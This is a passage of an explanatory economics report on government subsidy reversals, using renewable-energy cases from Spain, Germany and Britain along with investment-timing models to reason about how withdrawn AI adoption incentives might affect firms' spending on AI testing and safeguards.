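# Subsidy reversals in technology adoption and what they imply for AI deployment and safety investment

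## What a subsidy reversal is and what it has to do with AI safety

Governments often pay households and firms to adopt a new technology before it can compete on price. They do this because early buyers bring costs down for later ones, or because the technology has a public benefit, such as cleaner air, that no single buyer has reason to pay for. Many countries have subsidised wind and solar power for decades. Several governments now offer similar support for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly as tax relief for firms that buy AI systems and for the data centres that run them.

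A subsidy reversal occurs when a government cuts, suspends or rewrites public support earlier than it told recipients to expect, or otherwise breaks its word to them. Ending a subsidy on its announced date is not a reversal. The connection with AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, is indirect. Firms that build or use AI decide how much to spend on tests and safeguards, and a subsidy affects both the money they have and what they expect the government to do next.

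### How the support works

A feed-in tariff is a fixed price per unit of renewable electricity, guaranteed for a set number of years. The local utility usually pays this price to the owner of a rooftop solar system, according to *Feed-in tariff* (2013), an explainer from EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. In Germany, a small system that starts up between August and December 2026 earns 7.70 cents for each kilowatt-hour of surplus power (*Arbeitshilfe EEG-Vergütungssätze ab 1.8.2026*, 2026, a worksheet from DGS, the country's solar energy society). The rate holds for 20 years from start-up (Solaroffensive Augsburg, *Erneuerbare-Energien-Gesetz und Solarspitzengesetz*, 2026). A household that sells 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year at this rate collects €385 a year, or €7,700 over 20 years.

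A tax credit is subtracted directly from the tax a company owes. OECD's *DX Investment Promotion Tax Incentive* (2026) describes Japan's credit for digital investment as worth up to 5% of approved spending on cloud and AI systems, capped at 20% of the year's corporate tax. At the full 5% rate, a company that spends ¥200 million earns a credit of ¥10 million. If its tax bill is only ¥40 million, the cap reduces the credit to ¥8 million.

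A sales tax exemption saves a buyer money at the time of purchase. Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, counts around 38 to 40 US states that waive sales tax on data centre servers, cooling equipment and electricity. Where the waived tax would have been 7%, an operator that buys $100 million of servers saves $7 million, whether or not it makes a profit that year.

An ordinary tax deduction lets a firm subtract a cost from its taxable profit, and an enhanced deduction lets it subtract more than it spent. The Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Harness AI as a Strategic Advantage* describes a 400% deduction on up to S$50,000 of AI spending a year, for the 2027 and 2028 tax assessments. A firm that spends the full S$50,000 subtracts S$200,000, which cuts its tax bill by S$34,000 at the 17% corporate rate. An ordinary deduction would save it S$8,500.

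The credit, the exemption and the deduction are adoption incentives, which lower the cost of taking up a technology. A feed-in tariff pays for what the technology produces afterwards, so its recipients depend on the government to keep its promise for much longer.

### Four types of reversal

The mildest type of reversal lowers the rate for newcomers after giving notice. A German law of 2022 cuts the solar tariff for new systems by 1% every six months, so the rate fell from 7.78 cents in the spring of 2026 to 7.70 cents in August. Systems already running are grandfathered, meaning they keep the rate they started with. A cut on a published schedule is hardly a reversal, but it becomes one when the government speeds up the schedule, as the US Congress did with its tax credits for wind and solar power. U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Applauds End of New Federal Wind and Solar Subsidies*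 (2026) gives 4 July 2026 as the date when the credits end for new projects not yet under construction. Companies had about a year to prepare.

Closing a subsidy suddenly to newcomers leaves no such time. One example is Spain's 2012 moratorium on tariffs for new installations, which *Why the future of European renewables policy may be decided in Washington* (Egenhofer, Alessi and colleagues, 2016) mentions among the country's many policy changes. Plants that already have a tariff keep earning it. The firms that lose have paid for land, designs and permits but have no power to sell yet.

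A retroactive change lowers support for projects already built or approved. Lawyers sometimes use "retroactive" more narrowly. In *Determinants of Policy Risks of Renewable Energy Investments*, Gatzert and Kosub (2016) call a law retroactive only if it applies to transactions completed before its publication, and retrospective if it applies from publication onwards but changes rights that investors already hold. By this definition, cutting an existing solar park's payments for next year is retrospective, and demanding that it return last year's payments is retroactive. Most writers on energy subsidies use "retroactive" for both. For example, *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments* (2021) uses it for any adjustment of a subsidy after the fact.

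Investors fear this type most because they have already paid for their panels, while a newcomer who dislikes a lower rate can decide not to build. If the government cut the German household's tariff by 30% after five years, the household would lose about €115 a year for fifteen years, or about €1,730 in all.

The remaining type is repeated expiry and renewal. The standard example is the American tax credit for wind power, which Congress several times let lapse and then revived. Germany came close to a small version in 2026, when the government planned in August to end the fixed tariff for new systems of up to 25 kilowatts from the following January. On 30 November the governing parties agreed to keep the tariff for five more years, as taz's *Einigung bei Energiegesetzen* (2026) reports. Parliament still had to pass the package, and the European Commission had to approve the support, without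 which new systems would face a gap from January. Installers taking orders that autumn could not tell customers what their power would earn.

All of this creates policy risk, the chance that a government changes the terms on which an investment was made. Gatzert and Kosub cite a distinction between retroactive risk, where changes damage the finances of existing projects, and prospective risk, where frequent and unpredictable changes lead investors to demand a higher return on new projects. A government can create a lot of prospective risk without changing any existing contract.

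### Who pays for AI safety

Safety investment is spending to prevent harm from AI. It comes from developers, the firms that build AI models, and deployers, the firms that use those models in their own products or operations. A developer might pay for extra training so that its model refuses to help with a crime, or hire testers to attack the model before release. A deployer might have an employee read an AI system's answers before customers see them, or keep logs that let it trace a mistake to its source.

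*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a customer service chatbot, which may give unqualified legal advice when someone asks about cancelling a booking. The agencies can pay the developer to make the model safer for all of them, or each can train it further on its own data, which helps only that agency. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a similar division, in which one general developer moves first and specialists then adapt its product.

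The division matters because subsidies for adoption go mainly to deployers and data centre operators. A reversal affects a developer's safety budget only indirectly, by changing how many customers the developer has and how much they will pay.

### How a reversal might change safety spending

The most familiar worry is that firms will rush deployment before a subsidy ends, because they gain by acting before the deadline and testing is one of the easier things to shorten. Energy companies do hurry before such deadlines. Before the July 2026 cut-off, US solar companies secured federal support for enough projects to nearly double existing capacity, as Groom (2026) reported in *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush*. Orders for wind turbines reached a three-year high between April and June, according to Marketplace's *Wind energy projects boom as developers race to meet shorter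 deadlines* (2026), although demand for electricity from AI data centres also drove these projects. However, Marshall (2026) found in *5 questions answered as solar tax credits phase out* that many builders of large solar plants had planned ahead and that the deadline might cause little disruption. None of these reports covers the quality of the work.

How much a subsidy deadline rushes a firm depends largely on what the firm has to finish by then. The American solar companies had to begin construction, which leaves time to build carefully afterwards. An AI subsidy that required a firm to buy a licence by December would also leave time for testing, but one that required the system to be in use by December would not. AI deployers would plausibly cut corners under the second rule, though this is an inference.

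The prospect of a subsidy reversal can also discourage safety spending, because money already spent on safety can lose its value when support ends. Suppose a clinic spends $60,000 on a checking step for an AI system that drafts letters to patients, and the step prevents $25,000 worth of errors a year, so it pays for itself during the third year. If the clinic can afford the AI system only with a subsidy, and the subsidy stops after two years, the clinic switches the system off and has lost $10,000 on the checks. A clinic that expects this will buy cheaper checks or none. Developers are less exposed, since they spread the cost of safety training over customers in many countries. Some of a deployer's spending also keeps its value, since staff who have learned to catch one model's mistakes can probably catch the next one's.

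The last route is through credibility, the extent to which firms believe a government will keep an announced subsidy or rule. A firm that has seen a government withdraw a promised subsidy may also doubt that its safety rules will last, and put off the cost of complying with them. Tselika, Tselika and Demetriades (2025), in *Policy stability is key to renewable energy investment*, argue that confidence can suffer without an actual reversal. They cite a French proposal to suspend new renewable projects, which never came into force but, in their view, still showed how fragile investors' trust was. Governments have already changed their tone on AI. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasts the caution of the G7 countries soon after the release of ChatGPT with their statement at the Alberta summit, which promotes adoption and mostly neglects possible malfunction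 or misuse.

The weak point in this argument is the step from subsidies to rules. The officials who cut a tax break and those who enforce a safety law may have different motives, and firms know that. A reversal can even signal stricter rules. In Washington State, Governor Bob Ferguson proposed a plan that would end the last tax exemption for new data centres and require operators to pay for their power, meet water standards and disclose their power and water use. That plan gives companies little reason to expect lax regulation.

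Ending a subsidy could also make AI use safer by slowing reckless deployment. A generous tax break draws in firms that would not otherwise have used AI, and some of them will have nobody able to supervise it. Those firms may be the first to drop AI when the tax break ends. Total safety spending would then fall without any system becoming more dangerous. For example, if 1,000 firms each spend $10,000 a year on checks and 400 of them give up AI after a cut, safety spending drops by $4 million, but the other 600 firms check their systems exactly as before. Spending per system in use is therefore a better measure than total spending. Whether a cut makes AI use safer depends largely on whether firms mainly drop AI or keep it and spend less on checks. Both could happen in the same country, with a rush before the deadline and a slowdown after it.

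### What anyone has measured

No published study appears to measure what happened to safety spending after a government withdrew an AI subsidy. The closest statistical study, *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments*, examines how retroactive subsidy changes affected renewable energy investment in the European Union between 2000 and 2017. It does not measure safety.

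The evidence on AI comes from economic models. In Tsoy's model, a subsidy aimed directly at safety work raises the amount firms do, which suggests that withdrawing it would lower that amount. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a subsidy for each unit of AI that a deployer uses. The developer can respond by changing its fee and how adaptable its AI model is, which may offset the benefit to the deployer. If so, deployers may lose less from a reversal than the full amount of the subsidy.

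There are also some early cases. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) describes several US states repealing or narrowing their exemptions, and *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026) reports that Arizona has frozen its own through 2029. These cases are months old and concern buildings and servers, not the employees who check a chatbot's answers. So the argument that reversals affect AI safety rests on analogy with energy, on models and on a handful of recent events.

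### Where the comparison with wind farms breaks down

The analogy holds only as far as an AI deployment resembles a wind farm. The most obvious difference is how long the asset lasts. A wind farm runs for two decades or more, and Hancher, Talus and Wuestenberg (2021), in *Retrospective application of legal rules in the European Union*, stress that energy investments need large amounts of capital and take long to pay back. A firm that rents an AI model over the internet can replace it within months. The promises are also shorter, which gives a government less time to break them. Singapore's deduction covers two years of assessment, while a German solar tariff lasts twenty years.

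The timing of costs also differs. Tselika and colleagues put more than 80% of a renewable project's costs before the first sale of power, so the owner has already spent most of the money when a later cut comes. An AI deployer mostly pays as it goes, by subscription or by the amount of text the model handles, and can stop. Data centres are closer to wind farms in this respect. Safety measures also resemble wind farms, because setting up checks, training staff and collecting test data may be among the few things a deployer pays for in advance. That would make them the part of an AI project most exposed to a reversal.

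The price of a given level of AI performance has also been falling much faster than solar prices did. French auditors found in 2018 that installing solar panels cost a quarter of what it once had, and the government went on to cut existing tariffs, expecting to save €350–400 million a year, according to PV Tech's *French retroactive solar tariff cuts and the remedies available to developers*. One driver of policy risk, according to Gatzert and Kosub, is a strong fall in technology costs that subsidies don't follow. Because AI prices fall faster, an AI subsidy can look too generous within a year or two, but losing it also does less harm. If the price halves every year, a deployer that loses a 20% subsidy is back to its old cost in about four months.

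Subsidies differ most in their size relative to private spending. A solar plant that feeds all its power into the grid at a fixed tariff gets its whole income from the tariff. For a data centre, Collins puts the effect of losing the exemption at upwards of 7% of costs, which an operator with eager customers might absorb. The exemption is a large sum for a state, and Cobler and Mahajan (2026) report in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* that Texas alone gives up more than $1 billion a year. Small deployers may depend more on their subsidy. A Singapore firm that spends S$50,000 on AI gets back S$25,500 more than an ordinary deduction would give it, or about half of what it spent, so a reversal could decide whether it uses AI at all.

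## Models of investment when support may be withdrawn

A firm that thinks a subsidy may disappear can invest quickly to collect the money, or hold back for fear that the money will stop after it has built. Economists have modelled both responses, and their results appear to conflict because the models differ in how they treat firms that already receive support. The models all start from the observation that a firm can gain by delaying an investment that would be profitable today.

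### The value of waiting

Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) illustrates this with a widget factory. The factory costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

If the firm builds today, it expects $100 a year starting at once, which is worth $1,100 today. After paying for the factory, it is $300 better off. Business schools usually teach students to invest whenever a project is worth at least what it costs, and by that rule the firm should build.

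Suppose the firm waits a year instead. If the price rises to $150, the factory is worth $1,650 and the firm makes $850 by building it. If the price falls to $50, the factory is worth $550, so the firm doesn't build and loses nothing. The expected gain is half of $850, or $425, which is worth $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now. This difference is the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by delaying an irreversible investment until it knows more.

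Waiting is worthwhile only if the firm could not get its money back after building and can still invest later. The first condition makes waiting worth more to a data centre operator than to a deployer that rents its AI model by the month. Pindyck notes that a rival about to enter the market, or a patent about to expire, can take away the chance to invest later.

Waiting also costs the firm a year's income, which matters more when the factory is cheap. In Pindyck's example, the lost income equals the benefit of waiting when the factory costs $642. If it costs less, the firm should build at once.

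### When to stop waiting

The value of most projects drifts up and down all the time instead of jumping once. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out the best timing for such projects and found that, for reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the costs. When the cost is fixed, the rule is:

V* = C × β/(β − 1)

C is the cost of the project, and V* is the value the project has to reach before the firm should invest. The number β is always greater than 1, and it is the positive solution of this equation:

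½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

Here r is the interest rate. The payout rate, δ, is the income that a finished project yields each year as a share of its value, which a waiting firm misses. The volatility, σ, measures how widely the project's value swings in a typical year. The difference r − δ is the average rate at which the project's value grows. Solving for β gives:

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

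With an interest rate and a payout rate of 5% each and a volatility of 20%, the terms with r − δ drop out, and 2r/σ² is 0.10/0.04, or 2.5. So β is 0.5 plus the square root of 2.75, about 2.16, and β/(β − 1) is about 1.86. A firm should not spend $100 million on a project until it is worth about $186 million.

Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, explain the rule as a trade-off in which waiting for a higher project value brings a larger profit but a longer expected delay. They show that the firm should account for the delay by multiplying its eventual profit by (V₀/V)^β, where V₀ is the project's value today and V is the value the firm is waiting for. Suppose a project costs $100 and is worth exactly $100 now. Waiting until it is worth $150 brings a profit of $50, which is worth about $20.80 today. Waiting for $250 brings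 a profit of $150, but because the expected wait is longer, this is also worth only about $20.80 today. The best target is $186, which makes the investment opportunity worth about $22.50 today.

More volatility makes waiting more attractive, because a firm that has not yet invested can go ahead after good news and hold off after bad news. With the same interest and payout rates, a volatility of 10% gives a multiple of 1.37 and a volatility of 30% gives 2.5. If unpredictable government decisions make a project's value more volatile, firms will require a higher multiple before they invest. Pindyck therefore argued that stability and credibility may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives. But this reasoning leaves out subsidies that a firm can secure by acting early.

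### Why the models disagree

Adding a subsidy to Pindyck's example, which has none, shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose the government gives $100 to any firm that builds the factory, and may withdraw this grant next year regardless of the price of widgets. A firm that waits will get the grant only if the grant still exists and the firm decides to build. A firm that builds today keeps the $100 if the government protects existing recipients, but otherwise could lose it after building the factory. The table gives the firm's expected profit in today's money.

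| Chance that the government withdraws the grant | Build now, existing grants safe | Build now, existing grants at risk | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400 | $400 | $432 |
| 50% | $400 | $350 | $409 |
| 75% | $400 | $325 | $398 |
| 100% | $400 | $300 | $386 |

When existing grants are safe, the firm builds immediately if it puts the chance of withdrawal above 70%. When those grants are at risk, the firm always prefers to wait, and the advantage of waiting grows from $32 to $86 as withdrawal becomes more likely.

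Boomsma and Linnerud's *Market and policy risk under different renewable electricity support schemes* (2015) examines how the prospect of losing support affects investment in power projects. If investors expect the government to end support retroactively, they wait for a higher return, which slows investment. If they expect it to end support only for new projects, they invest sooner. Boomsma and Linnerud also found that the risk of termination can add a lot to an investor's total risk, especially in the retroactive case.

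Other models assume that existing recipients keep their support. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Barbosa, Nunes and colleagues, 2020) models a government that may cut a tariff at any moment, but only for firms that have not yet signed a contract. In the model, the electricity price at which a firm decides to invest falls as the cut becomes more likely or larger, because firms hurry to sign while the old tariff lasts.

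Nagy, Hagspiel and Kort (2021), in *Green capacity investment under subsidy withdrawal risk*, let the firm choose how much to build as well as when. A higher chance of withdrawal led the firm to invest earlier but in a smaller project, probably because it builds before demand has grown and so for a smaller market. *Green Capacity Investment under Subsidy Withdrawal Uncertainty*, an abstract for a talk on a nearly identical model, describes the subsidy as a lump sum. Once the government has paid a lump sum, it has nothing left to withhold, so the finding of earlier investment is compatible with Boomsma and Linnerud's result.

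An AI adoption incentive that a firm claims in the year it spends the money, such as Singapore's enhanced deduction, works much like a lump sum. Firms that expect to lose it would probably buy sooner and perhaps buy less. A sales tax exemption for data centres is only partly like a lump sum. The operator keeps what it saved on its first servers, but a repeal could take away the tax-free electricity and replacement servers it counts on for years afterwards.

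The size of the subsidy matters too. Barbosa and colleagues describe a model by Ritzenhofen and Spinler in which the government may replace a fixed tariff with the market price. Uncertainty about this switch sped up investment when the tariff was far above the market price and delayed it when the two were close. In Hagspiel's *Green investment under time-dependent subsidy retraction risk*, a firm offered a tariff that is small or has existed for a long time may do best to wait until the government abolishes it, then invest if the market is good enough.

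Hagspiel, Kort and Wen review this research in *Green Technology Investment* and conclude that firms generally delay investment when they hope for a favourable change in support and hurry when they fear an unfavourable one. If so, repeated expiry and renewal, as with the American wind credit, would produce a rush before each deadline and a wait after it, while firms hope for renewal.

A reversal can delay investment even if it does not lower investors' expected income. Boomsma and Linnerud, in *Renewable energy investment under the risk of change in support schemes*, consider a government that replaces a fixed tariff with a premium on top of the market price. They set the premium so that the owner's income is the same on the day of the change, and assume that prices have no trend. The project's expected value does not change, but its income now fluctuates with the market price, which gives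 investors a reason to wait.

In a model by Hagspiel and colleagues, a government can sometimes do better by not announcing when it will end a subsidy. The model assumes that the cost of a green technology falls unpredictably. In one version, the government announces the cost level at which it will end the subsidy. In the other, the firm knows only that the subsidy could end at any time. With the announcement, the firm may invest just before the subsidy ends, and that investment can be too early and too small from society's point of view. The case against announcing is stronger when technological progress is less predictable. The subsidy here reimburses part of the building cost, so firms that have already invested lose nothing when it ends. The result therefore doesn't support surprising firms that depend on continuing payments.

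### What certainty costs the government

A government that wants firms to invest sooner can promise them steadier support. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) uses a small example to show why this is expensive. A project costs a firm 6 and earns it 1 in each of two periods. Without a subsidy, the firm loses 4 if it invests in the first period and 5 if it waits until the second.

The government announces its subsidy rule at the start and pays in the second period. By then everyone will know whether public money is plentiful or scarce, which are equally likely. Each unit of subsidy costs the government 1 if money is plentiful and 2 if it is scarce. The government therefore promises two subsidy levels, one for each case.

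The firm needs an average subsidy of 4 to invest in the first period. The cheapest way for the government to provide this is to promise (8, 0), which pays only when money is plentiful. This costs the government 4 on average, and the firm breaks even.

But the government may be unable to tell when a firm invested, which lets the firm wait to see whether money is plentiful. If it is, the firm invests late and makes 8 − 5 = 3. If money is scarce, it stays out. Waiting earns 1.5 on average, which is better than breaking even, so the firm waits.

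The government can prevent this by promising a subsidy of 5 when money is plentiful and 3 when it is scarce. A firm that waits then makes 5 − 5 = 0 when money is plentiful, and would lose 2 by investing when money is scarce. A firm that invests at once still expects a subsidy of 4 and breaks even, so it gains nothing by waiting. The government's average cost rises from 4 to 5.5 because it now has to pay something when money is scarce. The firm is no better off, so the extra 1.5 serves only to get it to invest at once. Removing all uncertainty, with a subsidy of 4 in both cases, would cost the government even more, 6 on average.

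The government could avoid the extra cost by paying only firms that invested in the first period. This might work for some AI subsidies, since a tax office can check the date on an invoice for servers. It would be much harder for investment that governments have difficulty observing, such as spending on skills (Choi and colleagues' example) and much of a deployer's safety investment.

A government can commit to a subsidy that depends on future events, provided that it follows the rule it announced. Choi and colleagues cite the American Clean Electricity Production Credit, which was due to phase out once greenhouse gas emissions from electricity fell below a set level. Congress later ended it early for wind and solar power. Models of this kind assume that the government will not change its mind like this. For example, *Optimal Subsidy Design for Productive Investment across Markets* (Pavlis,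 2026) calculates the best way to divide a subsidy budget between markets, assuming that the regulator keeps to its schedule.

### Why governments break promises

Time inconsistency is a government's incentive to break a promise once firms have acted on it. Imagine a solar plant that costs $100 million to build and $1 million a year to run, and sells power worth $5 million a year. Over a 20-year life at 8% interest, it must earn about $10.2 million a year after running costs to pay for itself. The government therefore promises the plant a subsidy of $6.5 million a year.

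Once the plant is built, the owner can't recover the $100 million. Without the government's payments, the plant would still earn $4 million a year after running costs, so the owner would keep it open. The government can therefore cancel the payments, save $6.5 million a year and get the same electricity. But an investor who foresees this expects only $4 million a year, which is worth about $39 million over the plant's life, and does not build. The government then gets no plant, even if it made the offer sincerely.

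Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem can arise even if a government has the public's interests at heart and understands the economy well. A government that always picks the best policy for the current situation takes past investment as given, ignoring that firms based those investments on the policy they expected. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies were already holding back from new sources of oil because they feared future price controls.

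They also simulated a government that sets an investment tax credit based on its estimate of how firms respond. Firms then change their behaviour, and the government re-estimates and adjusts the credit. In one simulation, the first two rounds made the economy more stable, but the eventual result was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, investment and output swung more widely after every round. These calculations were stylised, but they show how fine-tuning a subsidy can do harm when firms are trying to anticipate the next change.

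A government can make its promises more believable by giving itself something to lose if it breaks them. If it wants firms to build more plants next year, it has a reason to pay for the ones they built this year. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) describes how economists used this idea of reputation to explain why a central bank might keep inflation low without a binding rule. Reputation is a weaker safeguard when a government plans no further rounds of support, or when a budget crisis makes savings now more important than investment later. A one-off AI adoption scheme may have the first problem.

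Another approach is to make promises slow to change. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass rules on taxes and monetary policy that take effect only after two years. A similar delay for subsidy cuts would fully protect an AI project that pays for itself within two years, but would do little for the owner of a new solar plant with a 20-year tariff. Governments can also hand decisions to an independent body, as many have done with interest rates, or sign contracts that courts will enforce. Paying the whole subsidy at the start removes the temptation to cut it later, but firms may then take the money and abandon the project.

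All these methods make it harder to correct mistakes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that simple fixed rules can work worse than discretion when they prevent a response to unforeseen events. This is a serious drawback for AI because its prices fall so fast.

### Quick deployment and slow safety spending

The risk of withdrawal matters more for investments that take longer to pay off. This report's own example uses numbers chosen for simplicity, not estimated from data. A firm can afford an AI system only with a subsidy. Each year there is a 25% chance that the government ends the subsidy and the firm switches the system off for good. The interest rate is 8%.

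With no risk of withdrawal, $100 due in a year is worth $92.59 today. With a 75% chance of receiving it, it is worth $69.44. Each further year of delay cuts the value in the same proportion, so the firm values future income as if the interest rate were 44%. In their model of a tariff that may change, Boomsma and Linnerud likewise raise the interest rate by the probability that the tariff changes. The table compares the value of $100 a year, paid at the end of each year, with and without the risk.

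| Years of income | Value without the risk | Value with the risk | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $178 | $118 | 34% |
| 5 | $399 | $191 | 52% |
| 10 | $671 | $221 | 67% |

Suppose the firm is considering a chatbot that costs $110 to set up and brings in $100 a year for two years, until a newer one replaces it. It is also considering a testing process that costs $250 to build and would prevent $100 worth of errors a year for five years, in this chatbot and its successors. If the subsidy were secure, both would be worth paying for. With the risk of withdrawal, the chatbot still earns about $8 in present value, but the testing process loses about $59, so the firm deploys the chatbot and skips the tests.

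Long-lived safety investment therefore loses a larger share of its value than quick deployment does if the firm pays for it at the start and it becomes worthless when the subsidy ends. Some safety spending, such as staff training, keeps part of its value. If half the benefit of the testing process outlasted the AI system, the process would lose 26% of its value instead of 52%, which is less than the chatbot loses. A firm that rents a monitoring service by the month risks almost nothing, because it can cancel the service when it cancels the chatbot.

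The result also fails if the firm would keep using AI without the subsidy. The firm would be poorer, but its tests would prevent as many errors as before. Some deployment also takes longer to pay off than safety work does, so the risk of withdrawal is a bigger problem for a data centre that needs ten years to recover its costs than for a two-year testing programme.

Safety spending might also make withdrawal less likely, since a serious accident could turn voters against the subsidy. This gives firms as a group a reason to be careful, but a single deployer among thousands has little influence on whether the subsidy survives, so it would probably ignore this benefit.

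## Case histories: renewable energy support in five countries

In theory, firms hurry to build when only new projects stand to lose a subsidy, and hold back when the government might also cut payments to existing ones. Spain, Germany, Britain, China and the United States provide examples of both. All five governments supported wind or solar power while the equipment was getting cheaper, and later offered less to new projects. Only Spain deeply cut payments to plants already selling power.

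### Spain

Until early 2007, a new one-megawatt solar plant in Spain earned at most 23 cents for each kilowatt-hour it sold. A decree of June 2007 raised the rate to 41.8 cents. A plant producing 1,500 megawatt-hours a year would then earn €627,000 instead of at most €345,000. *Energy subsidies at times of economic crisis*, by Mahalingam and Reiner, lists the rates under each later decree, and the table gives those for a new plant of this size on open ground.

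| When the plant qualified | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| 2004 to early 2007 | 21.6–23.0 |
| Mid-2007 to September 2008 | 41.8 |
| Late 2008 | 32.0 |
| End of 2009 | 29.1 |
| End of 2010 | 25.9 |
| End of 2011 | 12.5 |
| From 27 January 2012 | None |

The higher rate set off a boom. Spain installed more than 2,500 megawatts of solar panels in 2008 alone, although a 2004 decree had aimed for 150. Mahalingam and Reiner report that investors earned 10–15% a year, compared with original estimates of 5–9%. They also cite a finding that Spain's tariff was about 50% higher than Germany's at the time, even though Spain gets far more sun.

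In September 2008 the government lowered the rate and capped the new capacity that could qualify for it. Almost nobody built a solar plant in 2009. But panel prices were falling quickly and the government left the new rate almost unchanged until early 2010, so solar power became very profitable again.

The cost of Spain's renewable energy subsidies exceeded the budget because the government promised a price and let investors decide how much capacity to build. By 2013 solar panels supplied about a tenth of the country's renewable electricity but received more than half of the support. Each megawatt-hour of solar power cost €334 more than the market price of about €43.

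The authorities held electricity prices down instead of passing this cost on to consumers. If it costs 18 cents to supply a kilowatt-hour, including subsidies, and the customer pays 15, somebody has to lend the other 3. In Spain this debt, called the tariff deficit, reached €29 billion by 2013, or about 3% of GDP. The recession made it worse, because electricity use fell by 4.7% between 2007 and 2012, leaving fewer sales to cover the fixed payments. Support for fossil fuels also added to the system's costs, at €1.94 billion in 2011 compared with €4.9 billion for renewables.

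Plants already running accounted for nearly all of this bill, so closing the tariff to new plants could not reduce it. In 2010 the government therefore limited the hours per year for which existing plants could claim the tariff, and ended their payments after 25 years, as part of measures meant to save €2.3 billion over three years. A plant that runs at full output for 1,500 hours a year but can claim for only 1,250 loses the tariff on a sixth of its power.

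In January 2012 a newly elected government closed the tariff indefinitely to all new renewable projects. At the end of that year it introduced a 7% levy on the revenue of every power plant, and in February 2013 it stopped raising renewable payments in line with consumer prices. In July 2013 it replaced the tariffs altogether. Each plant would now receive enough for a "reasonable" profit, given its age, its cost and the subsidies it had already collected. Plants that had earned well in their early years therefore got less, and wind farms from before 2004 got no further subsidy.

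More changes followed in 2014. Egenhofer and colleagues estimate that investors had put around €50 billion into projects under the rules that the government replaced in those two years. Some foreign investors later won arbitration awards against Spain. New wind capacity fell from 1,112 megawatts in 2012 to 175 in 2013 and 28 in 2014.

The government had good reason to act. Investors were earning more than anyone had intended, in a country with very high unemployment, and the 2013 reforms helped to contain the deficit. Its predecessors had made the expensive mistake in 2007 and 2008, when they failed to lower the rate for new investors while they could still do so without breaking a promise.

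### Germany

Germany also paid high prices for solar power, but it never cut the tariff for existing installations. Under its Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000, a new solar installation earned 50.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, and from 2002 the rate for new installations fell by 5% a year. A household planning an installation for 2003 could work out in advance that it would earn about 45.7 cents until 2023. Parliament raised the rates for new installations in 2004 but kept yearly reductions.

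A fixed schedule of tariff cuts works only if costs fall about as fast as the law assumes, and after 2008 panel prices fell much faster than that. Parliament therefore adopted a formula that tied the cuts to the amount of solar capacity recently installed. In the 2012 version, the tariff for new systems fell by 1% a month, or about 11% a year, if installations were between 2,500 and 3,500 megawatts a year. If they exceeded 7,500 megawatts, it fell by 2.8% a month, or about 29% a year. Officials don't need to know what panels cost to use this formula, because a surge in installations indicates that the tariff is too generous and also lowers it.

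The formula could not keep up with the collapse in panel prices, so parliament made extra cuts for new installations in 2010 and 2012, some at short notice. The rate for a small roof system fell from 43.0 cents in 2009 to 19.5 cents in April 2012. Germans still installed more than 7,000 megawatts each year from 2010 to 2012, with rushes before the cuts, then less than 2,000 in 2014. Scheduled reductions did not prevent a boom and a slump, but they kept Germany's tariff closer to costs than Spain's, and Mahalingam and Reiner judge that it tracked costs well from 2005 to 2012.

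Keeping every promise was expensive. Mahalingam and Reiner put support for renewables at about 0.6% of GDP in both Germany and Spain. The subsidy averaged €25 per megawatt-hour of all electricity generated in Germany and just over €20 in Spain. A small German system from 2009 will earn 43 cents per kilowatt-hour until the end of 2029. Selling 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year brings it €1,720, while a system that started up in August 2026 gets €308 for the same amount of surplus power.

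German consumers paid for renewable energy support through a surcharge on their electricity bills. In 2014 it reached 6.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €218 a year before sales tax for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Households paid more because energy-intensive companies paid a reduced rate. In July 2022 the government stopped charging consumers and began paying the cost from the federal budget.

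Germany's surcharge had faults, but it raised the money in the year it was needed. Although Germany and Spain spent a similar share of their income on renewables, only Spain let the cost build up as debt until a financial crisis forced the government to deal with it. Egenhofer and colleagues name Germany among the countries that avoided damaging or retroactive changes and were on track to meet their 2020 renewable energy targets.

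### Britain

Britain also left existing households' tariffs alone, but it changed the terms for newcomers much more abruptly. In 2011 a household with new solar panels earned 43 pence for each kilowatt-hour generated. That autumn the government announced a rate of 21 pence for systems completed from 12 December, a date that fell before its public consultation on the change closed. A household whose panels produced 3,400 kilowatt-hours a year would lose about £750 a year if the installer finished a day late. Courts later stopped the government from applying the cut so early.

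In 2012 the government adopted a formula much like Germany's, with reductions every three months, but this didn't prevent a second shock. In the summer of 2015 it proposed to cut the tariff for homes by 87%, from 12.47 pence to 1.63 pence, at the start of 2016. Households and other small generators rushed to install solar systems before the cut. They added 18,346 in September 2015, 59% more than in August and the most in any month for three years, according to official data in pv magazine's *UK*. The solar industry's trade association estimated that 27,000 jobs were at risk, and the body that runs its consumer code warned of rushed work like that of 2011–12. The government eventually settled on 4.39 pence, a cut of about 65%.

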